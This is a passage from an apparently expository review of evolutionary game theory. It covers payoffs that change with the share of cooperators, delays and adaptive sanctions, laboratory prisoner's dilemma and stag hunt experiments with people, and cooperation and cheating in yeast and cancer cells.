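The population settles at one half only because the payoffs reverse exactly. Partial cooperation itself depends less on the exact payoffs, because a population always has a single stable mixture of cooperators and defectors if a lone cooperator gains when everyone else defects and a lone defector gains when everyone else cooperates. If a lone cooperator loses in both states, cooperation may survive only above a tipping point, or not at all.

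The direction of the feedback also matters. Suppose that game A or game B applies at full defection and that cooperation improves incentives, so that both gaps are −1 at full cooperation. Both games then become bistable, even though game A is temptation-driven. The tipping point is 58 per cent cooperation for game A and 54 per cent for game B.

Quetti, Civilini and colleagues (2025), in *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation*, analysed all the pairs of game classes in a model of this kind. They found that a population can settle at a mixture of cooperators and defectors even though the game it plays there is a stag hunt, and they call these cases chimera games. Game B in the second row of the table is an example. At 23 per cent cooperators, its gaps are G = −0.27 and F = 0.08, so that share would be a tipping point if the payoffs were fixed.

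An extra cooperator makes cooperating more attractive, as in any stag hunt, but also moves the game towards a prisoner's dilemma. The mixture is stable because the second effect is stronger, by a factor of about six in this example. Game A, which has the same gaps at full defection, settles in a snowdrift game instead. The rule that the larger gap decides between a mixture and a tipping point therefore cannot be applied to the game a population is currently playing, because the payoffs may change when behaviour does.

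Payoffs may also change unevenly as cooperation spreads. Quetti and colleagues weight the full-cooperation game by x² instead of x, so the game changes little until cooperation is common. If the game is a stag hunt with G = −1 and F = 0.1 at full defection and a prisoner's dilemma with G = F = 1 at full cooperation, cooperators always die out under the linear weight. Under the squared weight, there is a tipping point at 10 per cent cooperators and a stable mixture at 60 per cent.

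### Slow and delayed responses

Payoffs can lag behind cooperation because pollution takes time to clear and authorities act on old figures. Quetti and colleagues added this delay by making current payoffs depend on the share of cooperators some time ago. In their example, the gaps are G = −0.75 and F = −0.4 at full defection, and both are 1 at full cooperation. The population settles at 34 per cent cooperators if the delay is shorter than about 4.2 time units (the units used earlier to compare the speeds of games A and B). With a longer delay, cooperation rises and falls indefinitely, because players keep responding to incentives set by an earlier level of cooperation.

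Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, instead gave the environment dynamics of its own. A fish stock regrows and a pollutant decays, so the environment drifts towards a level set by the current share of cooperators. In the model of Weitz and colleagues, by contrast, it keeps improving or deteriorating until behaviour changes. The same reversed prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs of game A or game B, then has a different fate in each model:

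| How the environment responds | Outcome with exactly reversed payoffs |
|---|---|
| At once | Settles at one half cooperators |
| At once, but after a delay | Settles at one half if the delay is below about 2.5 time units, cycles otherwise |
| Drifts towards a level set by the share of cooperators | Settles at one half at any speed |
| Keeps improving or deteriorating | Circles for ever |

Tilman and colleagues also studied other payoffs, under which a lone cooperator among defectors and a lone defector among cooperators both gain. They found that such a population cycles only if the payoffs satisfy the inequality of Weitz and colleagues and the environment responds slowly enough. With gaps of −0.5 in the depleted state, game A settles however fast the environment responds. Game B settles only if the environment closes the distance to its new level at a rate above about 0.06 per time unit,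 and cycles at slower rates.

Tilman and colleagues describe the incentives in terms of leading and following. In a rich environment, G₁ is the incentive to lead a gold rush by being the first to exploit the resource, and F₁ is the incentive to follow one. In a poor environment, −F₀ and −G₀ are the incentives to lead and to follow an environmental movement. If nobody gains by leading in either state, the population is bistable. If players gain by leading in both, cycles are possible only when they gain more overall by following.

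This explains why a simple model of a fishery does not cycle between overfishing and cutting back. The profit from fishing harder depends on the stock, not on how many others fish hard. Leading and following are therefore equally profitable, as in a donation game, and the fishery settles at a stable mixture of high and low effort. Cycles can appear if fishers become more efficient as their method spreads. Tilman and colleagues also expect cycles where grasses compete with legumes, which add nitrogen to the soil. Each type does well in the soil the other creates, and established plants usually spread more easily than the first arrivals.

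Cooperators can also use up the resource. In Cheng, Wang and Meng (2026), *Spatio-temporal evolution of cooperation*, cooperators hunt and defectors live off the catch, so more cooperation means less prey. Higher payoffs for cooperators did not always increase cooperation in this model, because the outcome also depended on how much prey there was. Letting players and prey spread through space could turn regular cycles into chaos.

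### Sanctions that adapt

A society can change its payoffs by tightening sanctions when defection spreads and relaxing them when it declines. In *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas*, the strength of sanctions, β, rises whenever the share of cooperators is below 1/(1 + θ) and falls when it is above. With payoffs scaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, the sanction lowers the temptation gap by βT and the punishment gap by ηβT, where η is, as before, the fraction of a defector's loss that the cooperator receives.

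Weak sanctions play the part of the rich environment in the model of Weitz and colleagues, and strong sanctions that of the depleted one. The equations are the same, so the earlier results carry over. A prisoner's dilemma reaches a stable mixture only if

η > F/G

Since η cannot exceed 1, only a temptation-driven prisoner's dilemma can settle in this way. For games A and B, with their payoffs rescaled, the outcomes are:

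| Share of the fine that reaches the cooperator (η) | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | No cooperators | No cooperators |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | Growing swings | No cooperators |
| 0.25 to 0.8 | Stable mixture | No cooperators |
| Above 0.8 | Stable mixture | Growing swings |

Sanctions are at full strength where cooperators die out, but they do not help because a lone cooperator among defectors still loses. In game B that loss is large, so cooperators need to receive most of the fine to spread.

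The paper's example has T = 2 and S = −0.6, so G = 1 and F = 0.6, with θ = 1. At η = 0.2, everyone ends up defecting. At η = 0.4, the population cycles through a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a harmony game as sanctions tighten and relax. At η = 0.6, it moves in closed loops. At η = 0.8, it settles in a snowdrift game with half the population cooperating and sanctions at 44 per cent of their maximum. The paper calls the cycles at intermediate η limit cycles, which would keep a fixed size. But Weitz and colleagues proved that swings in this system grow towards the extremes, so long periods of near-total cooperation should alternate with long periods of near-total defection.

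Adaptive sanctions can also make a population bistable. In a stag hunt with T = 0.9 and S = −0.6, full cooperation without sanctions and full defection under maximum sanctions are both stable when η = 0.2. When η = 0.8, only full cooperation is stable. Sanctions that also harm cooperators can make a snowdrift game bistable, which it is not when payoffs are fixed. With T = 2, S = 0.6 and η = −0.4, the population settles either at half cooperators or at full defection, where the strongest sanctions make cooperating even less attractive.

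## Experiments with people and microbes

Researchers can test the theory by changing the payoffs and seeing whether individuals cooperate more or less, or by letting a population interact for many rounds and seeing whether it settles at a mixture of cooperators and defectors or moves away from a tipping point. Most prisoner's dilemma experiments measure individual choices. The best evidence on population dynamics comes from experiments with stag hunts, hawk-dove games and yeast.

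### How people respond to payoffs

Although defection always earns more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, between 23 and 77 per cent of people cooperated in most of the one-shot experiments described here, depending partly on the payoffs.

Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation in PD Games*, compared four one-shot games that combined a high or low T with a high or low S, with R and P fixed. Two of these games differ in the same way as games A and B, where A has both the higher T and the higher S. Greed, measured as (T − R)/(T − S), and fear, measured as (P − S)/(T − S), both helped to predict choices, and greed had the larger effect. People should therefore cooperate more in game B (greed 0.11, fear 0.44) than in game A (greed 0.44, fear 0.11), although Rapoport's index is the same for both.

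Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also depended on participants' experience in earlier coordination games, in which players do best by matching each other. Those who had reached the best equilibrium in those games cooperated more, especially if they had played the same partner repeatedly.

Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, removed the influence of earlier games by having 348 people make a single choice each. The payoffs were in dollars, with T = 7, P = 2 and S = 1, and only R varied:

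| R | Temptation gap | Punishment gap | R − P | Rapoport's index | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 23% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 34% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 51% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.67 | 60% |

Participants also guessed how many others had cooperated, and their guesses rose with R, as did those of 199 newcomers who only read the instructions. But each extra dollar of R lowers the temptation gap by a dollar and raises R − P by a dollar, so the experiment cannot show which of the two changes made people cooperate. The punishment gap was always 1, and none of the four games was punishment-driven.

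*Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. It measured risk as (P − S)/P and temptation as (T − R)/T. Risk best explained differences in cooperation between one-shot games, while temptation best explained them between games repeated a known number of times. Women cooperated more than the average man when risk was low and less when it was high.

In a post for the LSE Business Review, Mengel concludes that people often fail to cooperate out of fear of exploitation rather than greed. She uses the example of the television show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants each choose to split or steal a jackpot. Contestants whose opponent steals get nothing whether they split or steal, so the punishment gap is zero, while stealing from an opponent who splits doubles their winnings. Contestants cooperated surprisingly often, but they also talk before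 choosing, which tends to raise cooperation. In the Spanish experiment on networks, the punishment gap was also zero, yet cooperation fell to about 30 per cent.

### Changing one incentive at a time

Payoffs in published studies vary for many reasons, and so do the instructions and procedures. Gächter and colleagues therefore designed eight games around Mengel's two indices and a third, efficiency, defined as (R − P)/R. Each index had a high and a low value, and the eight games covered every combination. R was always 500. The table gives the gaps in the payoffs themselves, with the share of people who cooperated:

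| Game | G | F | R − P | Students, all eight games | Online workers, all eight games | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 300 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| 2 | 100 | 180 | 300 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| 3 | 300 | 110 | 300 | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| 4 | 300 | 180 | 300 | 38% | 40% | 53% |
| 5 | 100 | 220 | 100 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| 6 | 100 | 360 | 100 | 33% | 48% | 50% |
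| 7 | 300 | 220 | 100 | 28% | 45% | 56% |
| 8 | 300 | 360 | 100 | 28% | 42% | 53% |

In the first main experiment, 162 students and 160 online workers were to play all the games without learning the results until the end, but 3 students and 39 online workers dropped out. Moving from low to high temptation lowered cooperation by about 9 percentage points among students and 11 among online workers. Moving from low to high efficiency raised it by about 10 points among students and 6 among online workers. Risk had no significant effect.

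In the second experiment, 1,609 online workers played one game each. Higher efficiency still raised cooperation by about 7 points, but neither temptation nor risk had a significant effect. In a preliminary experiment, 62 people played 15 games, and again only efficiency had a significant effect.

*Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Gaechter, Lee and Sefton, 2020), an earlier paper on this work, reported that temptation had the largest effect and recommended curbing it. With more evidence, the 2024 paper instead recommends raising the benefit of mutual cooperation, because only that worked in all three experiments, which had 1,993 participants in total.

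When P rises from 200 to 400 and the risk index stays at 0.55, the punishment gap doubles from 110 to 220, so the efficiency effect could be partly an effect of the punishment gap. This seems unlikely, because lowering S widens the gap without changing R − P, and doing so made no significant difference in any comparison, even when the gap grew from 220 to 360.

The eight games also include no pair like games A and B, which divide the same total gap in opposite ways. The experiments therefore show how people respond to each incentive, but they do not directly test whether temptation-driven games produce more or less cooperation than punishment-driven games of equal severity.

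### Why the studies disagree

One reason is the choice of games. Gächter and colleagues reanalysed the 73 games in Mengel's data that people had played once or with changing partners. Across these games, cooperation was about 2.6 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in the risk index. The difference was 1.4 points in the 66 games with T > R > P > S. In the 36 of those that also met 2R > T + S, it was 0.5 points and no longer statistically significant.

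Gächter and colleagues suggest that S matters more when 2R is less than T + S, because an unequal outcome then gives the pair the highest total, and a higher S makes that outcome more acceptable. But the smaller sample makes the estimate less certain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 2.9 points to a rise of about 2, which includes Mengel's original result.

Another reason is that changing one payoff changes several incentives. Christoph Engel and Lilia Zhurakhovska had people play 11 games that differed only in P, and found less cooperation when P was high. A higher P increases the punishment gap and reduces R − P, so either change could explain the result. Dividing the gaps by P or T adds another problem. If everyone playing game A gets an extra 10, whatever they choose, the gaps stay the same, but the risk index falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the temptation index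 from 0.4 to 0.13. Studies that pay different fees for turning up may therefore be hard to compare.

People may also respond more to a contrast between games than to the incentive itself. Gächter and colleagues tentatively suggest this is why temptation mattered only when each person played several games. Players are likely to notice the temptation when they see T change from 600 to 800, but may miss it if they play only one game and have nothing to compare it with.

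People also differ in their attitudes to risk. Au and colleagues used an index, r, that exceeds one half exactly when a game is punishment-driven. They found that risk-averse people cooperated more when r was low, and risk-seeking people cooperated more when r was high. The average effect of risk may therefore depend on who takes part. Gächter and colleagues caution that r also rises when T falls or R rises, so risk-seeking people may have been responding to lower temptation or higher efficiency.

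Expectations provide a more general explanation. A player who thinks that a share q of others will cooperate expects to lose qG + (1 − q)F by cooperating. The replicator equation contains the same expression, with the actual share of cooperators in place of the expected share. Someone who expects 60 per cent cooperation should therefore give the temptation gap one and a half times as much weight as the punishment gap. Gächter and colleagues add that people who expect defection mostly want to defect anyway, so the punishment gap affects few decisions.

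Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, combines such expectations with concern for the partner. Suppose that a player values each unit of the partner's payoff at α units of their own. Cooperating is then the better choice if

α > [qG + (1 − q)F] / [q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P)]

The numerator is the player's expected loss from cooperating, and the denominator is the partner's expected gain. In game A, the threshold rises from 0.125 for a player who expects no cooperation to 0.8 for one who expects everyone to cooperate. In game B, it falls from 0.8 to 0.125. A player with α = 0.3 therefore cooperates in game A only if they expect less than 36 per cent cooperation, and in game B only if they expect more than 64 per cent.

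Hashidate assumes that players know their own α but not their partner's. When the temptation gap is larger than the punishment gap, people who expect more cooperation are less willing to cooperate, so there is only one symmetric equilibrium. With R = 5, S = 0, T = 10 and P = 1, and α spread evenly over the range where beliefs matter, about 57 per cent cooperate. When the punishment gap is larger, people who expect more cooperation are more willing to cooperate, and two equilibria can exist. With R = 1, S = −2, T = 2 and P = 0, either everyone cooperates or nobody does. The equilibrium without cooperation is fragile in this example, because if players expected even a little cooperation, more would cooperate than they expected.

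This theory could explain why two groups with the same payoffs and the same concern for others behave differently. The games of Charness and colleagues cannot test it because none was punishment-driven. Three were temptation-driven, and the one with R = 6 had equal gaps. Hashidate proposes having many separate groups play the same game to see whether their cooperation rates form two clusters, one high and one low.

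It is also uncertain why R − P matters. People who want the highest total payoff, people who want to help whoever earns least, and people who dislike inequality all have reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Schneider and Shields (2022), in *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, designed an experiment to separate these motives.

### What a single choice leaves out

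If half the participants in a one-shot game cooperate, the population could be at a stable mixture, at a tipping point, or halfway through a decline. These cases differ in how the advantage of cooperating changes with the share of cooperators, but a single round gives data for only one share.

People who care about their partners, or who want to do the right thing, weigh more than the money gaps T − R and P − S. Their effective gaps may have different signs from those in the payoff table, which would explain why so many cooperate in a game where defection always earns more. Average cooperation can also mislead, because ten groups with 50 per cent cooperation each have the same mean as ten groups split evenly between none and full cooperation, but only the second pattern suggests bistability.

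Letting one player move second separates the two payoff gaps. A player who has seen their partner cooperate chooses between R and T, and one who has seen their partner defect chooses between S and P. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, used eight games of this type. Few second movers matched both cooperation and defection in all eight. Second movers did so more often in games where defecting on a cooperator gained them less and where it reduced the cooperator's payoff more.

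In repeated games, players can also respond to what their partners have done. In the model of repeated meetings, the temptation gap determines whether defectors can invade a population of reciprocators. This fits Mengel's finding that temptation mattered most in repeated games, although her games, unlike the model's, had a known last round.

In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea had pairs play one of four versions of the prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds, earning money continuously and switching between cooperation and defection whenever they liked. Players repeated this for 32 to 36 periods, changing partners each time. In most cases the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 per cent. It was less than half that when the experimenters divided the minute into eight rounds, and close to zero in one-shot games. When a partner can answer a defection within a second, there is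 almost no time to profit from it, so the temptation gap nearly disappears.

### Stag hunts and tipping points

In a stag hunt, the monetary payoffs alone create two equilibria, so experimenters can look for a tipping point without making assumptions about what players value. *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck, 2001) compared three games with the same tipping point but different incentives to choose the better strategy. Eight groups of eight people played each game for 75 periods with random partners.

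In all three games, R = 45 and S = 0. The first game had T = 42 and P = 12, the second T = 40 and P = 20, and the third T = 35 and P = 40. The temptation gaps, G, are therefore −3, −5 and −10, and the punishment gaps, F, are 12, 20 and 40. F/(F − G) is 0.8 each time, so hunting stag is the better choice only if more than 80 per cent of others do it. But the slope of the advantage line, F − G, rises from 15 to 25 to 50, so the replicator equation predicts the same tipping point in all three games and faster movement away from it in each successive game.

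Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, give the shares of people hunting stag in periods 1 and 8. Their figures for the game with the smallest incentives also include eight groups from a later experiment. The last column shows how often a group of eight would start with at least seven stag hunters if each person chose independently at the average rate. Seven is the number needed to make stag the better choice for everyone.

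| T and P | Stag in period 1 | Stag in period 8 | Range across groups in period 8 | Groups expected to start above the tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 and 12 | 75% | 71% | 38–100% | 37% |
| 40 and 20 | 70% | 55% | 13–88% | 26% |
| 35 and 40 | 53% | 31% | 0–75% | 5% |

The average share of players hunting stag started below the tipping point and fell in all three games, faster when the incentives were larger. At the first-period shares, hunting hare earned an average of 0.75 more than hunting stag in the first game, 2.5 more in the second and 13.5 more in the third. The groups also ended with very different shares of stag hunters, as expected if some happened to start above the tipping point and others below it.

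The relative safety of hunting hare could also explain these data. A stag hunter's payoff could vary by 45 in all three games, while a hare hunter's could vary by 30 in the first, 20 in the second and 5 in the third, so hare was safest where the incentives were largest. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* reports an experiment that varied incentives and relative safety separately. Increasing the incentives had no effect when the ratio between the payoff ranges stayed constant, but making hare relatively safer sharply increased the share of people choosing it. People may therefore respond to safety directly, as well as to the difference in average earnings that the replicator equation uses.

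Dal Bó and colleagues combined data from eight earlier experiments, with 970 participants in 90 sessions. Most of these games had a tipping point of at least 67 per cent, but a few had lower ones. These are the results for treatments with other tipping points:

| Tipping point | Stag in period 1 | Stag in period 8 | Range across sessions in period 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 91% | 96% | 92–100% |
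| 50% | 69% | 90% | 70–100% |
| 69% | 73% | 53% | 36–69% |
| 75% (three treatments) | 47–60% | 0–56% | 0–100% |
| 88% | 52% | 0% | 0% |

Stag hunting rose where the initial share was well above the tipping point, and collapsed where it was well below. It also fell in the treatment with a tipping point of 69 per cent, although 73 per cent hunted stag at first. An average so close to the tipping point is a poor guide to whether each session started above or below it.

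Risk dominance was a less reliable guide. When stag was risk-dominant, meaning the tipping point was below 50 per cent, most people chose it by period 8. But some sessions reached full cooperation even though hare was risk-dominant. Dal Bó and colleagues found that the share of stag hunters rose with the size of the basin of attraction, the range of starting points that leads to full cooperation, which has size 1 − x*. They confirmed this in their own experiment, where people played 16 different stag hunts in each round. But stag hunting was less common at intermediate basin sizes than in the earlier studies, so the setting also affects what people choose.

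Experience can carry over from one game to the next. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) found that people who played a series of similar but not identical stag hunts converged on the best equilibrium whenever a convention emerged. Ahn and colleagues found that earlier coordination games had a similar effect on play in the prisoner's dilemma.

These experiments support the existence of a tipping point better than they support its exact location. The shares above also cover only the first eight periods, too few to test the theory of rare mistakes.

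### Hawk-dove games and mixtures

Researchers who test partial cooperation in the laboratory have to explain why players would mix yielding and taking instead of dividing into those who always yield and those who always take. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) reports an experiment with a hawk-dove game, in which playing dove counts as cooperating. Payoffs accumulated continuously over 120-second periods, so players could adjust to what others were doing.

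When all the players belonged to one population, the share of each strategy converged closely to the symmetric mixed equilibrium, as the replicator equation predicts. Oprea and colleagues then had the same people play the same game in two populations, with each person meeting only members of the other population. Behaviour moved clearly towards an equilibrium in which one population played hawk and the other dove.

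The snowdrift game with R = 3, S = 1.5, T = 4 and P = 1 shows why. In a single population, the stable mixture is one third cooperators. Suppose instead that members of two populations play only against members of the other, and that one population has 40 per cent cooperators and the other 30 per cent. Members of the more cooperative population meet 30 per cent cooperators, so they earn 1.95 by cooperating and 1.9 by defecting, and cooperation spreads. Members of the other population meet 40 per cent cooperators, so they earn 2.1 by cooperating and 2.2 by defecting, and cooperation declines. The difference therefore grows until everyone in one population cooperates and earns 1.5, while everyone in the other defects and earns 4.

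A temptation-driven game can therefore be bistable if players can tell which of two roles they have. In one stable state the first population cooperates and the second defects, and in the other the reverse happens. The initial difference between the populations decides which state they reach. Hauert and Szabó's lattice, on which players met one group and copied another, divided in the same way. The single-population result is among the clearest evidence that people can reach the predicted mixture. The two-population result shows how much that mixture depends on everyone drawing partners from the same pool.

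### Yeast that share digested sugar

Microbes let researchers observe natural selection itself instead of imitation. Baker's yeast prefers simple sugars but can live on sucrose if it produces invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose. The split occurs near the cell wall, and a producing cell captures only about 1 per cent of the sugar it releases. The rest diffuses to other cells, so producing invertase is a form of cooperation that burdens the producer.

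In 2009, Jeff Gore and colleagues created cheats by deleting *SUC2*, the gene for invertase, and grew them in mixed cultures with cooperators. According to *Bottom-Up Approaches to Synthetic Cooperation in Microbial Communities*, the cooperators could not make the amino acid histidine, so the researchers varied the growth disadvantage of cooperating by changing the amount of histidine in the culture.

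In most cases the two strains converged to an equilibrium in which both survived. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* notes that this agrees with predictions for snowdrift games and for public goods games with nonlinear returns.

A simple model shows how such a small private share of the sugar can be enough. Let x be the share of cooperators, e the fraction of its sugar that a producer keeps, and c the cost of production. Suppose that everyone receives x(1 − e) units of shared sugar, that producers get another e units, and that growth is proportional to sugar raised to a power a. The advantage of cooperating is then

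[e + x(1 − e)]ᵃ − [x(1 − e)]ᵃ − c

If a = 1, this equals e − c at every x, so the game is a donation game with a net cost, and cheats win whenever c exceeds e. If a is below 1, the first units of sugar matter most. With a = 0.15 and e = 0.01, a lone producer among cheats gains 0.5 from its private sugar, while a producer among other producers gains only 0.0015. Any cost between those two values produces a stable mixture. With c = 0.02, the outcomes are:

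| Share of sugar that the producer keeps | Outcome if growth is proportional to sugar (a = 1) | Outcome with diminishing returns (a = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | No cooperators | Stable mixture, 4% cooperators |
| 5% | Everyone cooperates | Stable mixture, 31% cooperators |
| More than 13% | Everyone cooperates | Everyone cooperates |

The gaps at the two ends determine the type of game but not the share of cooperators in the mixture. In the example with 1 per cent, the temptation gap is 0.0185 and the punishment gap is −0.48. The two-player formula would give 96 per cent cooperators, but the true figure is about 4 per cent, because the benefit of private sugar falls steeply once a few cells produce any.

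*Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* describes the same range of outcomes for yeast. The game can be a prisoner's dilemma, a snowdrift game or one in which producers win outright, depending on how much making invertase reduces fitness and what share of the sugar producers capture. Similarly, in an experiment reported in *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* (2024), cooperation spread when producers kept more of the resource.

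In *A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) combined experiments with a mathematical model and found that a yeast population containing both cheats and producers can do better than one made up entirely of producers. One reason is that yeast uses sugar less efficiently when sugar is abundant. This is a biological counterpart to Stark's dilemmas of partial cooperation, and here too selection need not lead to the mixture that is best for the group.

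### Cheats, collapse and population size

The yeast experiments described so far concern the share of each strain, but in nature the number of cells can also change. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* notes that most theory keeps population size roughly constant for simplicity. Sparse yeast populations grow poorly on sucrose because each cell receives little sugar from its neighbours.

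In 2013, Alvaro Sanchez and Jeff Gore followed hundreds of yeast populations that started with different sizes and shares of cooperators over 50 to 100 generations. Small populations collapsed, even though their share of cooperators rose as they shrank. Large populations with enough cooperators spiralled towards a stable state in which cooperators and cheats coexisted.

The experiment therefore found both a tipping point and a mixture in the same system. The tipping point separates survival from extinction and depends on both the number of cells and how many of them cooperate. It can appear even though cooperators have the advantage when they are rare. The population can still go extinct while the share of cooperators is rising, if it falls too low before they become common.

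The spiral resembles the damped oscillations in the model of Weitz and colleagues, with population size in place of the environment. When cells are numerous, cheats grow well on shared sugar and spread. The population then produces less sugar and shrinks, which favours producers because they keep a little of the sugar they make. Measuring only the stable mixture would have missed the harm done by cheats, which had almost no effect on the population's final size but made it less able to recover from a shock and to adapt when conditions deteriorated quickly.

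### Games between cancer cells

Cancer researchers have measured the payoffs directly instead of inferring them from where a population ends up. In 2019, Artem Kaznatcheev and colleagues mixed lung cancer cells sensitive to the drug alectinib with resistant ones at many starting shares and measured how fast each type multiplied. They fitted a straight line to each type's growth rate as a function of the starting shares. The values at the ends of the two lines are the four payoffs of a two-strategy game.

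The researchers repeated this with and without alectinib, and with and without fibroblasts, connective-tissue cells that often surround a tumour. With fibroblasts and no drug, each type grew faster than the other when it was rare. Game theorists call this game Leader. Its payoff gaps have the same signs as those of a snowdrift game, so it should lead to a stable mixture. Adding the drug or removing the fibroblasts changed the game to Deadlock, in which resistant cells grew faster whatever their share of the population.

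Neither type was a cooperator in the usual sense, because neither gave up any of its own growth to help the other. But the theory depends only on the signs of the two differences in growth rate, and the experiment shows that a treatment can change those signs. A drug can therefore change which types survive in the long run as well as how fast each one grows.

The researchers predicted the mixture in the Leader game from the fitted lines and did not observe it as an end state. Over longer periods, crowding, mutation or a curved relation between growth and cell shares could change the outcome. The yeast experiments, by contrast, followed populations to a lasting mixture but relied on a model for the underlying payoffs.
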